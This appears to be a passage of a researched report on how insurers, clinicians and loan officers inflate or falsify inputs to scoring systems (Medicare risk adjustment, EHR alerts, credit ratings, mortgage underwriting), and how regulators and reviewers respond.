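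Even accurate diagnoses can lead to overpayment. Suppose ten patients cost $5,000 each, and four of them have a disease that costs another $3,000, for a total of $62,000. Traditional Medicare records the disease in only two of the four. In the regression, the two patients with the diagnosis cost $8,000 each, and the other eight cost $5,750 on average because two of them are ill. The payment is therefore set at $5,750 per patient, plus $2,250 for each patient with the diagnosis. If an insurer covers the same mix of ten patients and records all four cases, it receives $66,500. It is overpaid by $4,500, even though every code is accurate, because the basic payment already includes the cost of the illness that traditional Medicare missed.

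The insurers' argument is thus a better defense against an accusation of lying than against a complaint about cost. It also supports a different remedy, estimating the weights from Medicare Advantage's own records, so that an insurer that found every case would receive the right amount. But insurers have had years of reason to inflate those records.

Some evidence also casts doubt on how much hidden illness insurers are finding. Oseran and colleagues (2025), whose work MedPAC describes, used laboratory results and medical records instead of submitted codes. After allowing for age and sex, they found no more obesity or chronic kidney disease in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare, although diabetes was more common. But in the payment data, Kronick and colleagues (2025) found that obesity was reported 96 per cent more often in Medicare Advantage, and stage 3 kidney disease 56 per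 cent more often. Under-recording in traditional Medicare could still explain part of these gaps, because laboratory results show how common a disease is, not who has coded it correctly.

Millions of diagnoses appear only in an assessment or a chart review, but if a patient has an illness, a doctor would usually be expected to treat it or at least review it during the year. Insurers told CMS that some chronic conditions do not generate a claim every year. That is plausible for a mild, stable illness, but a patient with such an illness probably costs less than the average patient on whom CMS based the weight.

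Insurers and their supporters also say that MedPAC ignores what members get for the money. An insurer that bids below the local ceiling receives part of the difference as a rebate and must spend most of it on members, for example on dental care or lower charges. Higher risk scores raise the ceiling and therefore the rebate, so the member whom the codes describe may share in the insurer's gain. Taxpayers bear much of the cost, and so do people in traditional Medicare, who pay higher premiums without receiving the extra benefits.

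The rebate also lets insurers compete through coding. MedPAC compares two insurers whose identical members cost $900 a month. One codes them at an average risk score of 0.97 and has $15 a month to spend on extra benefits. The other codes them at 1.03 and has $52. A third insurer, with a score of 0.97 and the top quality rating, has $49, so raising the risk score by 0.06 adds slightly more money for benefits than earning the top rating. An honest insurer may therefore lose members to one that codes more aggressively, even if the honest insurer provides better care.

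### A uniform deduction

Congress has required CMS to reduce Medicare Advantage risk scores since 2010. The reduction was 3.41 per cent in each of the first four years. The law set a minimum reduction of about 4.9 per cent for 2014, which rose to 5.9 per cent by 2018 and has not changed since. CMS may make a larger reduction but has never done so. MedPAC calculates that fully offsetting its estimate for 2026 would take a reduction of 9.3 per cent.

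This is a proportional version of the deduction in Kaur and colleagues' model, and it has the same weakness when insurers differ. In 2024, about half of the insurance organisations that MedPAC examined coded less heavily than the deduction assumed, so it lost them money. They covered 16 per cent of members. Eight organisations coded more than 20 per cent above traditional Medicare. A 9.3 per cent deduction would cost the light coders more and still leave the heaviest coders with a gain.

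The deduction also applies to the demographic part of the score, which nobody can inflate. The woman in the example loses 5.9 per cent of her demographic weight even if her insurer submits no diagnoses. When some organisations asked CMS to exempt that part, CMS replied that it was applying the factor as the law requires.

MedPAC would prefer to address the sources of the coding difference first. In 2016 it recommended ignoring diagnoses from health risk assessments and using two years of records instead of one. The second change would matter most for chronic illnesses that doctors in traditional Medicare record in some years but not others. A deduction would then cover any remaining difference, possibly at a higher rate for insurers that code more heavily. In 2026 several organisations also asked for tiered rates, but CMS kept a uniform rate for 2027, saying that the minimum deduction was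 sufficient according to its own analysis.

### Changing which diagnoses pay

In 2024 CMS began phasing in a revised formula, known as V28, which has applied in full since 2026. It dropped protein-calorie malnutrition and angina (chest pain from reduced blood flow to the heart) from the conditions that raise payment. Angina was an obvious candidate because, according to MedPAC, the fifth of Medicare Advantage contracts with the heaviest coding recorded it 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare did. According to a handout for doctors from the insurer GuideWell, CMS's reasons for leaving out a condition included poor prediction of costs and a lack of specified diagnostic criteria. Vague criteria give doctors more room to make a diagnosis that raises payment and make that diagnosis harder for auditors to disprove.

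CMS also gave all three diabetes categories the same weight. Compared with traditional Medicare, Medicare Advantage insurers had recorded uncomplicated diabetes less often and diabetes with complications far more often, which suggests that they were moving patients to better-paid categories. Equal weights remove any reward for doing so, but insurers are still paid more for patients with diabetes than for those without it. Equal weights also underpay insurers with many seriously ill diabetics and overpay those with mild cases. Dropping malnutrition similarly underpays insurers whose members really are malnourished.

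The revision also updated the data used to calculate the weights. According to a CMS fact sheet, the old formula used diagnoses from 2014 and spending from 2015, while the new one uses diagnoses from 2018 and spending from 2019.

MedPAC has 2024 scores under both formulas, so it can isolate the effect of the revision. Coding intensity was about 18 per cent under the old formula and 9 per cent under the new one. The reduction was also better targeted than the uniform deduction. Coding intensity fell by an average of 23 percentage points among organisations that had coded more than 25 per cent above traditional Medicare, and changed little among those that had coded below the traditional level. The reduction was still imprecise, however, as three organisations that had all been between 14.5 and 14.9 per cent ended up at 0.5, 8.6 and 11.8 per cent, presumably because they had relied on different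 diagnoses.

Insurers appear to have absorbed the lower payments without cutting extra benefits overall. They submitted lower bids, and rebates reached a record average of $222 per member per month in 2026. Some insurers or regions may have done worse than average.

### The rules for 2027

In January 2026 CMS proposed to refit the formula again, using diagnoses from 2023 and spending from 2024. Many insurers and other organisations objected, and in April CMS decided to keep the 2024 formula for another year to give the market time to adjust. CMS acknowledged that a formula becomes less accurate as it ages. It also reported that coding in traditional Medicare had become more intense between 2019 and 2024, and that this was the main reason the proposed weights differed from the current ones. When doctors record more mild cases of a condition, the average cost of a recorded case falls, and so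 does its weight. Although CMS caps the effect, some doctors in traditional Medicare now belong to groups that can earn more if their patients' risk scores rise, so the data behind the formula are more exposed to incentives than they used to be.

CMS (2026) estimates that average payments will rise by 2.48 per cent in 2027, compared with 0.09 per cent under the original proposal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments* (2026) puts the increase at nearly 5 per cent, or about $26 billion, including the continued growth of risk scores, which accounts for half of the money.

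CMS did adopt one new restriction, which takes effect in 2027. It will ignore diagnoses from a chart review unless the insurer links them to the record of a particular visit or service. Members who have just moved from another Medicare Advantage insurer are exempt, since the new insurer may not have the old visit records. Insurers submitted 88.8 million unlinked chart review records in 2023, and CMS could not match about 85 per cent of them to any visit, even when it allowed the dates to differ by up to three days. CMS expects the change to lower payments by 1.53 per cent on average.

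The rule makes a code easier to check, but it does not stop insurers from searching charts only for codes that raise their payments. One organisation warned CMS that insurers could recover many of the excluded diagnoses by linking them to visits. If the visit took place and the doctor documented the illness, the link would be legitimate and the payment would be the same as before. Insurers have until at least the end of January 2028 to submit their data for 2027, so it will take some time to see how many codes they link.

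## Clinicians who enter data to get past alerts and approval rules

Insurers submit diagnosis codes to increase their income, but a clinician who answers a prompt in a health record usually gains only permission to continue. A false answer may save the clinician a minute or get a patient a scan that the hospital's rules would not allow.

### How alerts work

An alert is a message that software displays when an entry matches a rule. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied a typical system at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. When a doctor ordered a drug, the software compared it with the patient's current medicines, using about 5,000 rules on drug interactions. If the combination was life-threatening, the doctor had to stop one of the drugs before going ahead. If it was likely to cause serious injury, the doctor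 could cancel the order or override the alert by selecting a reason from a list, such as a promise to monitor the patient or a statement that the patient had already tolerated both drugs. Milder interactions produced a notice that did not interrupt the order.

A hard stop blocks an order until the user enters information, such as a test result or the name of someone who approved the order. A soft stop usually requires the user only to acknowledge the message, according to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*.

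Several hospitals put hard stops on tests for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that can cause dangerous diarrhoea but some people carry harmlessly. If laxatives are causing a carrier's diarrhoea, a positive test can lead to antibiotics that the patient doesn't need. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* describes a hard stop at five Michigan hospitals. It applied to patients admitted more than three days earlier, and blocked the test if they had taken a laxative in the past 48 hours, were less than a year old or had recently had the same test. Only the medical director of infection prevention or a deputy could override the block.

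Software can easily check that a required field is filled in, but it often cannot check whether the answer is true.

### Made-up data and false times

*Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* (Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues, 2021) studied the internal medicine department of a Dutch hospital more than two years after it introduced a new record system. One physician described a prompt about a patient's medication that was identical to one from four weeks earlier. The system would not accept a prescription without new data, so, the physician said, "you are just going to make it up". A nurse described emptying a catheter bag at 11 pm and recording the time as 9.59 pm, because the system required staff to finalise the day's entries by 10 pm.

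Both accounts come from interviews, and the researchers observed neither practice. They watched four physicians and two support staff for about an hour each, but no nurses. Nobody else among the 17 interviewees described entering false data, so the study shows that some clinicians do this but not how often.

The researchers saw two physicians start a "patient visit" in the system before the patient had arrived. The software only let them order blood tests once a visit had begun, and they wanted to save time during the appointment. If the patient did not turn up, the system could still bill for the tests.

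The nurse thought a difference of half an hour or an hour was negligible. The physician worried more about invented data, which could create a false sense of safety. The prompt was meant to make someone pay extra attention to the patient's medication, and an invented entry makes it look as if someone did.

Clinicians can also avoid a rule without entering anything false. At two hospitals covered by *Quality Improvement in Pediatric Head Trauma with PECARN Rules Implementation*, a doctor who ordered a "Trauma Head CT" had to complete a form about the child's injury, but could avoid the form by ordering a "Head CT" instead. *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems*, a systematic review, cites prescribers who described entering nonsensical text in the box for a drug's purpose as a workaround for the antibiotic approval system.

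Poor alerts give clinicians a reason to treat all alerts as obstacles. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed 382 alerts in a Seoul emergency department and judged only 28 (7 per cent) clinically appropriate. They chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figure for all alerts may be higher. According to the computer logs, doctors changed or dropped 182 of the orders after an alert, but patients' records showed that in at least 155 of these cases the doctor placed the same order again within 48 hours. Doctors did not have to invent reasons, because these alerts did not require any, but the finding suggests that logs alone can make doctors look much more compliant than they are.

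### Comparing entries with the chart

The clearest comparison of doctors' entries with laboratory records involves CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, emergency doctors who wanted a scan had to enter the patient's risk factors and the result of a D-dimer blood test. If the patient was at low risk and the D-dimer was normal, the software advised against the scan. Because the doctors typed in the D-dimer result themselves, *Examining clinical decision support integrity* (Gupta and Raja, 2014) could compare each entry with the laboratory's value.

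Doctors entered accurate data for 1,175 of 1,296 patients (90.7 per cent). In 55 cases (4.2 per cent), an error allowed the doctor to avoid an alert. Ridley's *Study finds docs aren't 'gaming' decision-support software* reports that in 15 of the 55, the doctor entered a raised D-dimer although a normal result was already available. In the other 40, the doctor stated that nobody had ordered the test, although the laboratory returned a normal result. In some of those 40 cases, the doctor may not have known that a colleague had ordered it. Doctors also cancelled 21 of the 55 scans before they took place, which seems unlikely if they had lied to get them. The remaining 34 scans found no clots.

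The study did not assess motive, so 4.2 per cent is best read as an upper estimate of deliberate false entries about this test. But that figure is a share of all orders, including those for patients whose true results would have allowed the scan anyway, so the rate must have been higher among doctors who had something to gain from a false entry.

Interviews suggest what those doctors might gain. For *Barriers to the Use of Clinical Decision Support*, Richardson, Dauber-Decker and colleagues (2021) asked 12 emergency clinicians in New York why they skipped a similar tool. The clinicians cited lack of time, patients' expectations and fear of missing a clot, which could bring an internal review or a lawsuit. They could close the tool without answering, so they had no need to enter false data. A hard stop would prevent them from closing it unanswered, but they would still fear missing a clot.

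Most comparisons use doctors' notes, which are less reliable than laboratory results. Tajmir, Raja and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Radiography for Acute Ankle Injuries*, randomly assigned clinicians at an urgent care centre to order X-rays with or without software based on the Ottawa Ankle Rules, which identify injuries that are unlikely to be fractures. To look for gaming, one researcher compared a sample of entries with the clinicians' notes. In the software group, entries and notes conflicted in 1.3 per cent of visits and agreed in 10.7 per cent. In the rest, the notes were too incomplete to tell. Entries conflicted with notes in about one in nine of the visits that the researcher could judge, but this was probably only two visits.

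Recorded compliance with the ankle rules was 93 per cent with the software and 62 per cent without it, yet clinicians using the software ordered X-rays at more visits (64 per cent against 49 per cent). Clinicians who exaggerated symptoms to get an X-ray would produce this pattern. But their patients also had about twice the rate of serious fractures, so they may have needed more X-rays.

Results for antibiotics vary widely:

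- In 2022, Vanderbilt University Medical Center began requiring a reason for every outpatient antibiotic. Oertli, Staub and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of mandatory indications for outpatient antibiotic orders*, found that the reason matched the diagnosis in the clinician's notes in 613 of 644 visits to its walk-in clinics (95 per cent).
- *Detecting inappropriate total duration of antimicrobial therapy using semi-automated surveillance* reports mismatches in about 17 per cent of 400 patients. Doctors often chose a closely related condition, such as a simple bladder infection instead of a complicated urinary infection. About half of the mismatches affected whether the length of treatment appeared to follow guidelines.
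- At a hospital where doctors had to telephone for approval of certain antibiotics, 39 per cent of calls contained at least one clinically important inaccuracy, as Linkin, Paris and colleagues found in *Inaccurate Communications in Telephone Calls to an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (2006). A follow-up, *Effect of communication errors during calls to an antimicrobial stewardship program* (2007), linked inaccurate or incomplete information to errors in the treatment advice.

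None of these figures measures how often clinicians misreport deliberately, because a doctor in a hurry may pick the same wrong item from a list as one who intends to mislead. A match between the chosen reason and the notes doesn't prove honesty either, because at Vanderbilt the same clinician entered both. The share of prescriptions that suited the recorded diagnosis rose from 63 to 68 per cent after the change, and Oertli and colleagues suggest that having to give a reason made clinicians prescribe more carefully. But the share would also have risen if clinicians had prescribed the same drugs and recorded diagnoses that better justified them.

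Override reasons are even harder to check when they are promises. Slight and colleagues examined 121 medically acceptable overrides in which the doctor had promised to monitor the patient. The monitoring took place in only 43 (36 per cent). A doctor may make such a promise sincerely and then forget it. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so other doctors may do better. When doctors said that a patient had already tolerated both drugs, the records supported them in 63 of 78 cases.

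Taking data directly from the laboratory prevents clinicians from entering false values, but they can still give false reasons for overriding an alert. At a New Jersey hospital, software retrieved a patient's haemoglobin level automatically and displayed an alert about a blood transfusion if the level was above 7 grams per decilitre. Doctors could proceed after choosing an explanation. *Improving Blood Transfusion Practices in a Community Hospital Setting* (Sardar, Azharuddin and colleagues, 2018) found that guidelines did not support 48 per cent of the transfusions given after such an alert. The doctors' explanations may still have been sincere, since a doctor can believe that a patient needs blood even when guidelines do not support a transfusion.

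In 2022, UNC Medical Center in North Carolina began to require a specialist's approval for *C. difficile* tests that fell outside its guidelines. *Effects of a hard stop for C. difficile testing* (Doughman, Weber and colleagues, 2023) reports that 38 per cent of 85 such orders went ahead without approval. A senior doctor emailed 18 of the clinicians responsible to ask about their orders. Three had not known about the requirement, and two said their patients had refused the laxatives but nobody had recorded the refusal. In those two cases the chart was wrong and the doctor may have been right to order the test. The share of these orders that avoided approval fell from 53 per cent in the first month to 33 per cent in the sixth, as the hospital continued to follow up.

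Very little evidence exists on how often clinicians enter false information to get past alerts that use machine learning. The systems in these comparisons applied fixed rules, which clinicians can learn through repeated use. A model that combines hundreds of inputs might be harder to manipulate, but a doctor could still invent a reason for overriding it. Clinicians do distrust some automated warnings. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), one clinician reported often disagreeing with a sepsis flag and never having caught a new case because of it. Such distrust could lead to false entries, but it does not show that clinicians make them.

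### Exaggerating for the patient

Some clinicians misstate facts because they think a rule will otherwise deny a patient necessary care. Wynia and colleagues surveyed American doctors about this in *Physician Manipulation of Reimbursement Rules for Patients* (*JAMA*, 2000). Thirty-nine per cent said that during the past year they had at least sometimes exaggerated a patient's condition, changed a billing diagnosis or reported symptoms the patient did not have, to obtain insurance coverage. Doctors who worried more about prosecution for fraud were no less likely to do so. The survey relied on doctors to admit deception, and it counted doctors rather than claims, so it cannot show what share of insurance requests were false.

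The usual defence is that a doctor's first duty is to the patient. Approval rules are written for the average case, and the doctor may know something about this patient that the form can't record. An appeal can take longer than the patient can safely wait. Strict rules sometimes cause harm. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes emergency departments where requiring a pharmacist's authorisation dangerously delayed treatment. The hospitals later added an emergency override.

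One objection to exaggeration is that it harms other people. On a transplant waiting list, as in Göttingen, another patient may die. With insurance, everyone who pays premiums shares the cost, and with antibiotics, the harm includes resistant infections in people the doctor will never meet. Exaggeration favours patients whose doctors are willing to lie over equally sick patients whose doctors are not. It also hides the rule's faults, since an insurer that receives only claims that fit its criteria has no reason to think the criteria are too strict.

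The case for exaggeration is strongest when a rule is clearly wrong for a patient and no appeal could succeed in time, as may be true for the doctor in Finlayson and colleagues' opioid example. It is much weaker when the doctor could call a specialist who can grant an exception. At UNC, the specialists approved 33 of the 53 requests they reviewed, and none of the patients whose tests they refused later received antibiotics for *C. difficile*. The case is weakest for waiting lists, because moving one patient up pushes others down.

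Few patients can consent to the risk that a false entry will harm them later, because the doctor would first have to tell them about the lie.

### False entries that stay in the record

Other people and systems use a patient's record long after the original order. A physician in the Dutch study complained that colleagues ordered antibiotics without entering an end date. The drugs stayed on the patient's list after the patient had probably stopped taking them, which affected what the physician could prescribe.

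Shaded entries can also mislead a whole hospital. In May 1998 the rate of recorded hospital-acquired infections at the University of Virginia Hospital rose abruptly by 30 per cent. Calfee, Brooks and colleagues investigated and found no real outbreak (*A pseudo-outbreak of nosocomial infections*, 2003). The rise had begun in the same month and on the same wards as a programme to control antibiotic use. The programme required doctors to document an infection to justify an antibiotic, so they recorded infections in borderline cases that they would previously have treated without recording one.

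In *Antibiotic controls set loose a pseudo-outbreak* (Hospital Infection Control, 2000), Calfee said that about half of the increase came from a fall in the number of days patients spent in hospital, which raises the infection rate even when the number of infections stays the same. The team attributed the rest to the change in documentation. Recorded infections with no identified microbe roughly doubled. Many of these diagnoses may have been defensible, and Calfee did not think doctors had changed how they treated patients.

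A model trained on those records to predict infections would learn from a label whose meaning had changed partway through, and only on some wards. It might then treat a stay on one of those wards as a risk factor.

False entries can also distort what a model learns about treatment. In *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, a nurse described rating patients' risk as higher than it was so that a doctor would order physical restraints. The records would then show high-risk patients, many of whom came to no harm after staff restrained them. A model trained on such records could overestimate how many injuries restraints prevent and recommend them for other patients.

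## Loan officers and credit scores

Lending data are better than most health records for studying manipulation because a borrower either repays or doesn't, and researchers can compare that outcome with what the loan officer entered. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) made this comparison in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, using 242,011 consumer loan applications that a large European bank received between May 2008 and June 2010.

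### How the bank scored loans and paid its officers

The bank relied entirely on hard information, meaning facts that can in principle be documented, such as income and debts. It did not use soft information, such as an officer's impression that an applicant seemed reliable. The officer typed in the applicant's details, and the software returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The rating combined five scores. One came from an outside credit bureau, and three were based respectively on personal details such as age, the applicant's account with the bank and any earlier loan. The fifth was a financial score, based on the income, expenses, assets and liabilities that the officer entered.

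If the rating was worse than a cut-off, the software rejected the application and the officer could not override the rejection. But the officer could change an entry and request a new rating, which Berg and colleagues call a scoring trial. The bank's 5,634 officers ran 442,255 trials, an average of 1.83 per application, and one application went through 69.

Officers had to file documents such as a salary certificate with each loan, and risk managers later checked a random sample, but nobody checked every loan before the bank granted it. The bank's official systems kept only the last trial. One risk-management system stored every trial, but most officers didn't know that, and the bank had rarely used it.

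Officers could earn a bonus of up to 25 per cent of their salary, based on the volume and terms of their loans. Defaults did not reduce the bonus. The average fee for a successful application was about 20 times the extra fee for improving a rating by one notch, so most of the reward came from getting an application past the cut-off. The bank also ranked its officers at least once a week.

### What happened when the cut-off moved

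On 1 January 2009 the bank, worried about the economy, tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11. It left sales targets unchanged, so the officers had to sell as much as before to fewer eligible customers. The average number of trials changed as follows.

| First rating | Trials before 2009 (cut-off 14) | Trials from 2009 (cut-off 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
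| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |
| 24 | 2.63 | 2.40 |

The number of trials jumped between ratings 14 and 15 before the change, and between 11 and 12 afterwards. Applicants with a first rating of 12 were presumably similar in both periods, but officers ran more trials for them once a 12 meant rejection.

This broadly fits the earlier cut-off calculation, except that officers also ran extra trials for applicants who looked hopeless, such as those with a rating of 24. They may have done so partly because a trial takes only seconds, and an officer who doesn't know the formula can't be sure which cases are hopeless. A rejection also gives an honest officer a reason to check for typing mistakes.

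About 16 per cent of the applications that failed at first had a passing rating by the last trial. The improvement came from the financial score, while the other four scores hardly moved. Officers ran more trials for larger loans, which paid them more. They ran fewer for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on account histories that officers could not alter.

Berg and colleagues reproduce the trials for one loan of €4,000, all from the afternoon of 4 May 2009.

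| Time | Monthly income | Liabilities | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03:24 | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | Software rejects |
| 4:14:28 | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | Software rejects |
| 4:15:00 | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Officer rejects |
| 4:15:31 | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | Software rejects |
| 4:16:23 | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Officer accepts |

The extra €50 of income could be a genuine correction, but the changes to the liabilities are much harder to defend. The table does not show what the applicant really owed, but an officer who had found the correct figure of €10,000 would have had no reason to try €19,000 and then go back when it failed. Berg and colleagues chose this loan because it was striking, so it is weak evidence of how the average officer behaved.

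### Telling manipulation from correction

Most changes are harder to identify as honest corrections or manipulation. To separate the two across the whole sample, Berg and colleagues looked at defaults in the first 12 months of each loan.

Suppose the default rate is 8 per cent among borrowers who deserve a rating of 11, and 11 per cent among those who deserve a 12. If an officer corrects a mistake and the rating improves from 12 to 11, the borrower deserved an 11 and should be no more likely to default than others who do. If the officer instead enters a false, lower figure for the borrower's debt, the borrower still has the default risk of a 12. Loans that reached 11 after many trials should therefore have a default rate near 8 per cent if officers were correcting mistakes, and closer to 11 per cent if they were manipulating the data.

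The results point to manipulation. When the cut-off was 14, borrowers with a final rating of 14 defaulted in 7.1 per cent of cases after one or two trials, and in 12.1 per cent after more than two. When the cut-off was 11, the rates for a rating of 11 were 7.8 and 10.1 per cent. Earlier, when the cut-off was 14 and a rating of 11 passed comfortably, the gap at 11 was only about one percentage point, small enough to be due to chance. Applicants with complicated finances might need more trials and also default more often, but that would probably produce a gap at every rating, and Berg and colleagues found a clear one only at the cut-off.

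They also estimated the effect across all loans, controlling for the rating and for the characteristics of the customer, loan and officer. An increase of one standard deviation, from one trial to 2.63, was associated with a rise of 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points in the default rate. Relative to the average rate of 2.49 per cent, that is an increase of 12 to 16 per cent, though their introduction gives it as 10 to 15 per cent.

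Two other results offer clues to how officers manipulated the inputs. Defaults were higher when officers had made their changes quickly, which suggests they were trying out numbers rather than checking documents. Defaults were also higher when officers had lowered an applicant's reported debts or costs, but not when they had raised reported income or assets. This may be because officers can leave out a debt without a document but need one to add income.

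The default test can show that the final entries were too favourable, but not how many of them were lies. Officers who look for mistakes only after a refusal would also end up with loans somewhat riskier than their ratings imply, even if every correction was true.

The study appeared in a journal seven years later as Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*. The trial counts and default rates given here come from the 2013 working paper. The journal version describes a sample of almost a quarter of a million applications, consistent with the 2013 count, and reaches the same conclusion about manipulation. It also estimates that manipulation reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points, and reports that manipulation was widespread among officers and that low performers manipulated more towards the end of the year. The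 working paper had already found more trials among officers with few recent successes, but that pattern almost disappeared when it compared each officer only with their own record at other times.

### Paying officers for volume

The officers at the European bank all had the same kind of bonus, so the study could not compare them with colleagues on a fixed salary. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) makes that comparison in the small-business unit of a large American bank.

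In 2004 all of the unit's loan officers in New England earned a fixed salary. In January 2005 the bank cut the salaries of about half of them to 80 per cent of the old level and added a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the dollar amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on the speed of decisions. Officers lost the bonus if reviewers judged more than 5 per cent of their approvals unsatisfactory. The bank chose officers for the new scheme based on which of two old personnel systems held their records. The assignment wasn't random, but the two groups had handled similar applications and made similar decisions in 2004.

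The bank wanted officers to find new customers, but the officers did not bring in noticeably more applications, or better ones. They approved more of the applications they received, which raised the number of new loans by 31 per cent. The average loan also grew by 15 per cent. In about 17 per cent of cases they approved a larger loan than the customer had asked for, compared with about 3.5 per cent among officers on a salary.

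The new loans looked as safe on paper as the old ones, but 5.2 per cent of them fell at least 90 days behind within a year, against 4.2 per cent in the comparison group. Agarwal and Ben-David report this as a 24 per cent rise in defaults, or about 28 per cent with statistical controls. They conclude that officers had ignored unfavourable soft information, such as doubts that arose in interviews with business owners. The bank's risk managers noticed the defaults, and in early 2006 the bank returned everyone to a fixed salary.

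This account doesn't require anyone to have entered a false figure. Officers supplied one subjective input, a risk rating from 1 to 10 for each applicant. Under the bonus, the average rating did not change, but the ratings no longer predicted which borrowers would default. An officer who leaves a concern out of a rating hasn't necessarily lied, since the rating is a matter of opinion.

External credit scores also lost their predictive power for loans made by officers on the bonus, although officers could not alter those scores. Agarwal and Ben-David fitted a default model to the bank's 2004 loans and applied it to the 2005 loans. It worked for salaried officers but failed for those on the bonus, mainly on unusually large loans, which the 2004 data hardly covered. It still worked for normal-sized loans from officers on the bonus. So protecting an input from manipulation may not keep a model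 accurate if the intermediary also influences which cases are approved and on what terms.

*Perverse Incentives at the Banks* (Agarwal and Wang, 2009), an earlier analysis of what appears to be the same experiment, finds a larger increase in the number of loans, 44 per cent, but the same 24 per cent rise in defaults. It concludes that the bank lost money on the change. Its theoretical model implies that bonuses do no harm when lending relies on hard information, because the bank can verify what the officer submits. The European bank could also have verified its officers' entries, but it checked only a sample. When a bank can check information but usually doesn't, officers may be able to distort it almost as easily as they could an opinion.

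### Reviewers who expect inflation

A common safeguard is to have a second person approve the officer's work. In *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) studied 10,568 credit ratings of 3,661 small businesses at six Swiss banks. The ratings ran from 1 to 8 (safest). Each combined the firm's accounts and repayment history with the loan officer's answers to seven questions on matters such as management quality. The officer could then override the result by giving a reason, even one as vague as "bank-specific reasons".

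Just over three quarters of the ratings needed approval from a credit officer. The loan officers' pay, unlike the credit officers' pay, depended directly or indirectly on how much they lent. Loan officers knew in advance which ratings would need approval, because under the banks' rules this depended on the officer's rank and the amount at stake.

Brown and colleagues found that loan officers proposed higher ratings when a credit officer had to approve them. The credit officers seem to have expected this, and they reversed part of the inflation. More experienced loan officers inflated the parts of the rating that were hardest for a reviewer to check. Overall, requiring approval did not make the ratings more informative.

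The reviewers' correction has the same drawback as Medicare's uniform deduction. A reviewer who expects inflated ratings may mark down an honest one that a loan officer proposes, which gives honest officers a reason to start inflating too.

Three of the banks required approval for more than 90 per cent of ratings and two for almost none, so only one bank had a good number of ratings both with and without approval. Some of the difference between the two kinds may therefore reflect other differences between the banks. Brown and colleagues note that mortgage lending may be different, because a 2014 study by Berg found that internal risk management reduced credit risk there. Officers who assess small businesses have more discretion than mortgage officers, and more knowledge that a reviewer lacks.

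### Loans made for sale

A whole lender can also be an intermediary when it securitises its loans, selling them to investors who rely on the data that come with them. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) examines how securitisation affected American subprime mortgages (those made to borrowers with weak credit) between 1997 and 2006.

Suppose two applicants have the same credit score and want to borrow the same share of a home's value, but one mentions that her employer is about to close. A lender that plans to keep the loan has good reason to refuse her, but one that plans to sell it gets the same price for either applicant's loan, because investors see only the score and other recorded facts. Finding out about such problems takes time and earns that lender nothing, so it stops asking. Borrowers with the same recorded data are then riskier on average than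 they used to be, even though every recorded fact is true.

Investors bought about 35 per cent of subprime loans in 1997–2000 and about 70 per cent afterwards. Over the same period, lenders came to set interest rates more mechanically. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3 per cent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 per cent in 2006.

Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997–2000 and used it to predict defaults on later ones. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9 per cent defaulted within two years, but the model predicted only about 6 per cent. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small deposits, for whom soft information should matter most. They were smaller when the lender had full documents on the borrower's job, income and assets. As a check, Rajan and colleagues tested a model on low-documentation loans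 made in 1999 and 2000, before the growth in securitisation, and its average error was close to zero.

Refitting the model with data up to 2004 reduced its error for loans made in 2005 from 14.7 to 8.3 percentage points. The error was still too large because lenders' behaviour was still changing, which made even recent data out of date.

Falling house prices explain part of the failure, especially for the last loans in the sample. About half of the error remained after Rajan and colleagues refitted the model and allowed for changes in house prices. Default models have also failed in periods with hardly any private securitisation, so securitisation can't be the only cause. False entries would produce a similar pattern, so the prediction errors don't show how much of the problem came from false entries and how much from questions that lenders no longer asked.

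The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), emphasizes selection more. Lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics they reported to investors, even when unreported ones suggested a weaker borrower. The American officers did something similar under their bonus.

### Brokers and automated underwriting

Most American mortgage lenders now use software that works much like the European bank's. Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys mortgages, provides Desktop Underwriter, which uses the data a lender submits to recommend whether to approve a loan. Lenders can change the data and resubmit a case, often for good reasons. The trade article *Limits to Running AUS Transactions*, from National Mortgage Professional, notes that a borrower's verified income may differ from the amount first stated, or the terms of the loan may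 change. It says the main guidelines generally set no maximum number of submissions, and advises staff to record the reason for each one.

According to Fannie Mae's *DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022), the software warns the lender of possible data manipulation when the number of resubmissions is unusually high. The warning doesn't change the software's recommendation, and the lender remains responsible for the accuracy of the data. Fannie Mae still does more with resubmissions than the European bank did with its archive of trials. But the lender that receives the warning may want to sell the loan, so it has less reason to investigate than Fannie Mae does.

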